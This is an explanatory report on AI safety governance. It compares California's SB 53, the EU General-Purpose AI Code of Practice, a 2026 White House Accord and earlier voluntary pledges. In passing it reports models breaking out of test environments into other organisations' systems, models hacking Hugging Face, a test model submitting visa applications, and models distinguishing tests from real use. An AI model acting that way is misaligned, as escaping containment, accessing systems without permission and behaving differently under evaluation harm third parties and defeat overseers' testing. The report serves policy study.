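# How Safety Codes for Frontier AI Developers Combine Binding Duties with Voluntary Good Practice

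## What a safety code is and what makes it bind

A safety code is a written set of duties or practices for managing the risks of AI models. Legislatures have written some, independent experts have drafted others at the request of governments, and some AI companies have written their own. Some codes carry fines, while others depend almost entirely on a company's wish to be seen keeping its word. The main examples are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a September 2025 statute; the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act; and the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment that six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026.

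### Which companies the codes cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This definition is hard to turn into law because no single number measures a model's capability, so legislators have mostly counted the computing power used in training. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer, and most of the heavier duties apply only to that group.

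The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, once training takes more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a company can have frontier duties under EU law but none under California law. The European Commission describes the EU threshold as under review in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

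In an early discussion of how to regulate such companies, the policy researchers Toner and Fist pointed out that "frontier" can mean either the moving edge of what AI can do or any model above a certain level of danger, which over time includes models far behind the edge. They saw good reasons for counting operations, because the number is fairly easy to measure and verify and tracks capability well for a given type of model. But new methods may need less computing power, and a legal threshold gives developers a reason to count in ways that keep them below it. They compared this to how some American bank customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting line. As a partial remedy, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, whether the definitions need updating.

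### The risks and the safety framework

These codes deal with harm on a far larger scale than the everyday faults of chatbots. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user, which people in the field call loss of control.

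The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to the chapter to examine four risks: weapons of the same four kinds (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. The chapter sets no casualty threshold. Its definition of cyber risk is also wider than California's, since it includes models that make human attackers more dangerous, whereas the cyberattack clause in SB 53 covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

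In a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that malicious actors and state-associated groups were already using AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons was more indirect. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

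A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Its central part is a conditional plan. The company describes levels of risk in advance, states which safeguards each level requires, and tests its models as they develop. For example, a developer might set one level at the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen. If testing puts a new model at that level, the developer must have the matching safeguards in place before release, such as tighter security against theft of the model and live monitoring of its use. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

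Both the EU Code and SB 53 prescribe what such a document must cover. A signatory of the EU Code has to explain:

- when it will run lighter tests during a model's life, and why then;
- how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards each risk level would call for;
- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest level its models have reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to go ahead;
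- who in the company is responsible for which risk, and how it will update the framework.

California's list has ten topics and overlaps heavily with the European one. Unlike the European list, it doesn't include a forecast of future risk levels, but it does list some matters separately, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

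Companies began writing these frameworks before any statute required them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number a year earlier. But the frameworks depend on testing, and the 2026 assessment found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

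### Joining a code and breaking it

How binding a code is depends on whether companies must join it and on what happens to a company that joins and then breaks it. People often call a code "voluntary" or "binding" without separating these two questions.

No company has to sign the EU Code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the duties behind it come from the AI Act, and a company that trains models with systemic risk must meet them whether or not it signs. Signing changes how the company shows the regulator that it has met them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

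SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a large enough model, without the company having to sign anything. But a large frontier developer writes its own framework, so it decides much of what it will later have to obey.

A single code can also combine mandatory and optional parts. A core duty is a part that everyone covered by the code must follow or face a sanction. An optional module is a separable part that a company may leave out without breaching the code. Under SB 53, large frontier developers have a core duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and they face a civil penalty if they don't. The same section encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

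### The Cadbury report and the company board

Corporate governance codes, which set standards for how companies are run at the top, combined obligation and choice long before anyone wrote rules for AI. The model comes from Britain, where the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury in 1991, after company failures had shaken confidence in published accounts. The committee's report of December 1992 contained a short Code of Best Practice. Companies did not have to follow the code's provisions, but the Stock Exchange required every listed British company to state in its annual report whether it had complied, and to give reasons where it had not. This arrangement, known as comply or explain, spread to later British codes and to many other countries.

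Most of Cadbury's provisions concerned the board of directors, the group that answers for a company as a whole. Shareholders usually elect the directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and oversees the managers. Executive directors also run the business from day to day. The others are non-executive, and the independent ones among them have no ties to the company that could cloud their judgement. Because national laws arrange these roles differently, Samwald and colleagues use the broader term "management body", which covers both the executive function of running a company and the supervisory function of overseeing those who run it, whether one group does both or two groups divide the work.

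A board committee is a small group of directors who look after one subject on the board's behalf. The best-known example is the audit committee, which Cadbury recommended for every listed company, with at least three non-executive members. It deals directly with the outside auditors and can question them without managers present. This direct contact is the main reason for having the committee, because bad news otherwise reaches the board through the managers whose work it reflects on. The White House Accord follows this model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an independent board committee should receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from the auditors who check them.

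### Five sources of force

The consequences of breaching a safety code depend on where the code gets its force. The five main sources, from legally weakest to strongest, are reputation, a duty to explain departures, liability for false public statements, use of the code as evidence of legal compliance, and a direct statutory duty with penalties.

The White House Accord relies on reputation alone. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted that the text sets no penalties or enforcement mechanism; President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks such a promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, but only if someone notices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on an earlier set of pledges from 2023, using only what the companies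 had disclosed, and found an average of 52%. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure more than bad conduct, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

A company with a duty to explain cannot stay silent about its reasons. A London-listed company that rejected one of the Cadbury Code's provisions had to publish its reasons, so that investors could judge them. SB 53 similarly requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Weak reasons may still satisfy such a duty, so its effect depends largely on whether readers care enough to object.

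Liability for false statements applies to what a company has already published. SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. General laws against deceiving investors or consumers can have a similar effect. This approach appeals to enforcers because they can compare what the company claimed with what it did, without deciding how safe a model should be. A company could protect itself by claiming very little, so this kind of liability works best alongside a duty to publish.

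The EU Code has force because developers can use it as evidence that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard for the same duties. Companies that follow neither must show the Commission that they have adequate alternative ways to comply. A company that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas following the EU Code is, by the code's own terms, not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing can still help a company that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

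A direct statutory duty is the most binding kind of rule. In California, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The AI Act allows larger fines, which according to the European Commission's *Article 101* can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

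This order ranks the sources by legal strength, which may not match their effect on a company's behaviour. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, and a public scandal could easily cost more. One instrument can also combine several sources. SB 53, for example, includes a duty to explain, liability for false statements and direct penalties. The table compares the main instruments on joining and breach.

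| Instrument | Must a company join? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Harm to reputation; no penalty |
| A company's own safety framework, where no AI statute applies | No | Harm to reputation; possible liability if public claims about it were false |
| Cadbury's Code of Best Practice | Covered automatically if British and listed in London | The company must publish its reasons |
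| EU Code | No | The company weakens its evidence of compliance; the AI Act's duties and fines still apply |
| SB 53 | Covered automatically above the computing threshold | For large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Covered automatically | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

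## Voluntary pledges and how they can become law

In a voluntary pledge, a company publicly promises to behave in a certain way, usually alongside its competitors and with a government's encouragement. Breaking the pledge carries no penalty, so the pressure to keep it comes from the risk to the company's reputation and the possibility that officials will regulate. Signatories also have some reason to watch each other, since a company that spends money on safety wants its rivals to do the same.

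Wang and colleagues studied the American pledges of 2023 and described several ways a pledge can fail. A company may decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Even a company that means well may struggle if a measure only works when suppliers and competitors change too. A pledge can also do some harm by giving the impression that a company has changed its conduct when it hasn't.

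### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight commitments from the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about dangers, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on models' abilities and limits, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

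Its wording left large gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best.

To check whether the companies had kept their promises, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53% in the conference version of the paper (52% in another version).

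The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores are somewhat less alarming given that companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, and that Wang and colleagues thought the commitment a poor fit for signatories that largely do not develop models. However, Meta and Nvidia, which do develop models, were also among the 11 that scored zero.

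The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dealt more directly with catastrophic risks. Sixteen organisations accepted them at first, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The organisations would choose the thresholds themselves. They could also withhold commercially sensitive information from the public if publishing it would do disproportionate harm.

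As part of the Seoul pledge, every signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This commitment was easy to check, since it had a deadline and publishing a document was enough to meet it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework by late 2025.

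Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. They carried out the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

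Nearly all the documents shared several weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Plans for reducing the risk of losing control of a model mostly described research the company hoped to do. Frameworks also tended to switch to phrases like "may consider" when describing costly decisions, such as pausing development.

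Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done, whereas Stelling and colleagues measured what the frameworks contain, so their score of 18% does not mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. Their benchmark is also demanding, and one of its developers is a co-author of the study. The comparison among companies is more informative than the absolute scores. A company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything.

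Neither study can show whether signing changed what a company did. The earliest signatories of the 2023 pledge scored higher than the later ones, but they included the largest AI developers, which probably had more safety work to report anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done.

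### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 29, 2026 followed a run of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got outside the environments they were meant to stay in.

The idea for the Accord came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg talked to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the dinner, then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives. Two people familiar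 with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the pledge. The Hindustan Times listed others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had accepted the 2023 and Seoul commitments, so the new pledge had a narrower membership than those did. All six signatories were US companies.

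The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of the one-page text, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to put in place. These layers mostly concern who checks whom inside a company, the area where Stelling and colleagues had found the widest gap between common and best practice. For instance, seven of the 12 companies in their study scored zero on involving internal auditors.

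The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates, which the table matches to the four layers.

| Layer | Promise of September 29 | Date agreed on December 3 |
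|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
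| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The dates are tight, but most are start dates, so a company could meet all of them without completing a single audit. The promise about the board is weaker still, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

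The Accord has other gaps. The National Law Review pointed out that it contains no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, no testing methods, and no requirement to publish the results. No federal agency supervises compliance. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the text only requires the board committee to ensure that someone fixes it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described how a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the example is fair. Two companies could both keep the promise to hire an auditor and learn very different amounts about their own safety.

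Zuckerberg called the Accord a start, but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, praised the Accord's flexibility and welcomed companies' freedom to choose auditors without government licences. The National Law Review considered this freedom a weakness, because a company offers less credible reassurance when it chooses and pays its own auditor than when a public body appoints one.

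### Could consumer protection law punish a broken pledge?

The Accord has no penalties of its own, but breaking it might violate existing law. The Cato Institute argued that a public promise could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to act against a company that broke it. Cato cited no precedents, though there are some in privacy.

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC has applied this standard to companies that broke voluntary privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that included regular outside audits for 20 years. In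 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences, but a case based on the Accord would be difficult. Its central promise is to have "robust" controls, and almost any company could defend its controls as robust. The promise also concerns future conduct, so a company could reply that it was sincere when it signed but circumstances changed. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and most people who use a chatbot have probably never heard of the Accord. A business that asks about safety audits before it buys would make a better witness. Even with such a witness, a first case might end in an order rather than a fine, as Facebook's did.

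The December deadlines help an enforcer somewhat, because whether a company had hired an external auditor by a given day is a question of fact. A company that falsely told its customers it had would be committing ordinary deception. A case would be much harder to build on a poor audit, or on a board committee that aimed to meet and didn't.

The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, which would give him a close view of any breach and a stake in the Accord's success. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws without the White House's support. Consumer law looks like a plausible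 remedy if a company plainly lies about its compliance, but a poor one if the company just makes a weak effort to comply.

People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue without relying on the pledge. Duball described a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on laws including California's ban on unauthorised access to computers, which applies regardless of what the company promised.

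### Routes from pledge to law

Safety frameworks began as company practice and are now part of law. A few developers wrote them on their own initiative, and in May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to publish them. The EU Code (July 2025) and California's SB 53 (September 2025) then made them part of legal compliance. Some of the content barely changed. For example, Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their risks, and the EU Code requires a similar explanation. The main change is that developers can now be penalized in California for breaking their frameworks.

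A pledge can also remain vague after it becomes law. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53. If a company's framework says only that it "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that the company broke its word. Legislators who turn a pledge into law therefore need to decide how specific the promises must be and what happens to companies that break them.

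The Accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but it sets no date or condition for starting that process. The National Law Review suggested that Congress could require the controls, the outside assessments and the board committee, and that regulators could then add minimum standards for auditors. But Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) described drafts, however, that members of Congress and OpenAI had put forward in June.

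The White House's AI task force might speed up this process. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which began a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines, so the task force could in principle use what the companies have done by then.

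The task force has also acted without waiting for a plan. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the task force took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

Courts could also give the Accord legal force, though more slowly. The Cato Institute suggested that judges might treat it as an industry standard, so that a developer who ignored it would look careless in a lawsuit even if it had never signed. That standard would also apply to new companies, which the Accord otherwise leaves out. But establishing it would take litigation, and until then nobody could be sure what the standard was.

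A formally voluntary arrangement can also become compulsory in practice. The June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result amounted to licensing in practice.

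That conclusion is a reasonable description of the incentives. A developer who has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will think hard before refusing the government early access. But the arrangement differs from a normal licensing system, which has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a White House meeting in August was meant to end the confusion over the rules for frontier models, and that smaller developers were unhappy with a rulebook they could not see. As of early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. The Cato Institute had the same concern about the Accord, which defines the companies' responsibilities but puts no limits on the government's response, so the executive branch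 could choose its sanctions with little need to justify them.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly transition through a standards body that would start as voluntary and later become mandatory. This arrangement lets the body develop standards while membership is still optional, and lets companies prepare for rules they know are coming.

Britain's takeover code shows that a voluntary code can gain legal force, but that this can take decades. Financial institutions in the City of London set up the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers in 1968 to run a code for takeover bids. The Panel had no statutory powers, but firms that defied it risked losing the cooperation of everyone else in the market. It gained statutory powers only in 2006, when Britain had to implement a European directive. AI developers depend on each other much less than City firms did, so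 a voluntary body for AI would probably have less power over a company that refused to cooperate, and a greater need for a fixed date on which its code becomes mandatory.

Meanwhile, new statements of principle continue to appear alongside the Accord, among them the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026.

### Whether to start with pledges

The best argument for starting with pledges is that legislators do not yet know which rules would work. The National Law Review warned that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. While the rules are voluntary, companies can try different methods, and a legislature can later adopt the ones that proved practical. The frameworks after Seoul give this argument some support. At least one company had adopted each leading practice that Stelling and colleagues identified, so other companies cannot easily claim that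 those practices are impossible.

This argument depends on outsiders being able to see the results. Under the Accord, an auditor might discover that a common type of monitoring doesn't work, but the company would have no duty to tell the public or Congress. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices, so they may well learn from one another, but a legislature would learn much less.

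The most obvious drawback of voluntary pledges is delay. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later the federal government was still relying on a voluntary pledge. In many industries, a slow start is tolerable because regulators have improved safety by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues argued that learning from accidents may not be good enough for frontier AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. A pledge can also reduce the pressure for a law by making it seem that someone has already dealt with the problem.

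Another objection is that the companies that write a pledge also shape the law that follows. Zuckerberg drafted a text that would apply to Meta, and some companies had no say in it. The signatories have technical knowledge that officials lack, and drafting a rule does not prove that they wrote it in their own favour. But large companies can easily comply with some rules that would burden a smaller rival. Desai, who wants stricter audits, warned that an expensive process could shut smaller developers out.

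Companies can also loosen a standard while it is still voluntary. Stelling and colleagues found that some had made later versions of their frameworks less specific or less demanding, often without a clear justification. Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors', so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow and still claim to be no worse. A legislature that waits for an industry standard to settle before writing it into law may end up with a weaker one than it could have had at the start.

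## The European Union's voluntary code for meeting a legal duty

The European Union began with a law, whereas in the United States the pledges came first and a federal law may or may not follow. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places binding but very general duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Independent experts then wrote a code that spells out one way to meet those duties.

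### How the Code fits under the Act

The Act calls these companies providers and splits their duties between two articles. Article 53 applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to businesses that build the model into their own products, and it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

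Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also record and report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A provider relying on the article alone would not know how many tests to run or which kinds of thieves its security had to keep out.

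Article 56 fills this gap with codes of practice, which serve until a harmonised standard exists. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the first one. According to the European Commission, they held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then concluded that the code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. From then on, signatories could use it as evidence of compliance. Companies had a good reason to take part, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafting had failed.

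The Act originally let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the Union by a formal legal act. The effect of this was unclear. On one reading, a generally valid code would have become the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed this power. According to its preamble, codes of practice do not need such formal approval because they have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

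### What a signature is worth

The main legal difference between the Code and a harmonised standard is that following the Code creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. If the AI Office suspected that a provider had protected its model weights too weakly, a provider that had followed a harmonised security standard would be presumed to have done enough, and the AI Office would have to overcome that presumption. A signatory of the Code can present its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office may still conclude that it broke the Act. This disadvantage is theoretical for now, because no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists.

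The benefits of signing are mostly procedural. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes its demands more predictable and reduces paperwork. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Early signatories also had a year of leniency, until August 2, 2026, during which the AI Office would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith rather than violating the Act. That period is over, so the remaining benefits are the simpler process and the chance of a lower fine if a signatory violates the Act.

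### Chapters, commitments and measures

Separate groups of experts wrote the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both address the duties in Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter addresses the systemic risk duties in Article 55, which apply to far fewer companies. Its chairs assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet them.

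The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has several layers. Ten recitals explain its purpose and how to interpret it. Ten commitments then state what a signatory promises to do:

1. Write a state-of-the-art safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks that could come from the model, and develop scenarios for each.
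3. Analyse each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within it.
5. Add safeguards that hold up when people try to get around them.
6. Protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before putting it on the market.
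8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company, including at board level.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
10. Keep further records, and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk.

Each commitment has one or more measures that explain how to carry it out, some as broad aims and some as exact instructions. The appendices contain the technical detail. In Commitment 6, for example, a company promises adequate security. Under Measure 6.1, the company names the attackers it intends to keep out, including its own insiders. Measure 6.2 refers to a list of security practices in Appendix 4, any of which the company may replace with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing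 it.

The measures set a timetable for each new model. The provider must notify the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk. It must then confirm its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, the provider completes a full risk assessment and submits its model report, which justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and gives the conditions under which that justification would fail. After release, it monitors the model and gives outside evaluators access to it. At least once a year, it reviews the framework, including any failures to follow it.

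The Code leaves companies less room than the Seoul commitments do to define their own success. A signatory still chooses its risk levels, but they must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the level the model has already reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model. A regulator sees what the signatory has decided.

### Who signed and who refused

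The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small European firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Act expressly allows providers of less risky models to leave out the safety duties. Although the Act has no provision for a company that signs only the safety chapter, the Commission accepted xAI's signature.

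Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed a year later. Fourteen months after Meta objected to this detailed code backed by a regulator, its chief executive drafted the one-page White House Accord. Of the six companies that signed the Accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the full EU Code and xAI has signed one chapter, while Meta and Nvidia are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

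### Is the Code voluntary in name only?

The idea of using codes for these models seems to go back to a November 2023 paper by the French, German and Italian governments, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Critics of the Code can fairly argue that companies have little real choice, because a provider that refuses to sign has to design its own method of compliance and persuade the regulator that it is good enough. If Meta is right that the Code goes beyond the Act, companies that sign to make compliance easier are also accepting duties that no legislature approved.

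The Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is legally correct, because the compulsion comes from the Act, which elected legislators adopted. Meta has not signed the Code and still has access to the European market, and the 2026 amendment abolished the power that came closest to making the Code compulsory.

Where the Act only requires something "adequate", officials need a benchmark, and the Code is the only detailed one they have endorsed, so they will probably compare Meta's methods with it whether or not Meta signed. How much choice a company has in practice therefore depends on how far an acceptable alternative can differ from the Code, which no public decision has yet tested. A company that can show that cheaper methods are equally safe should succeed, since the Code's recitals encourage such alternatives.

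### Do signatories document their models better?

If signing changed how companies behave, signatories should at least be more open about their models than other companies. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark to help German public authorities choose AI models, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions drawn from the AI Act's requirements. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42 points, and the 21 from other providers averaged 26.3, a gap of about 3% of the maximum score.

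Even this small lead came almost entirely from one of the seven areas that they scored.

| Area of documentation | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

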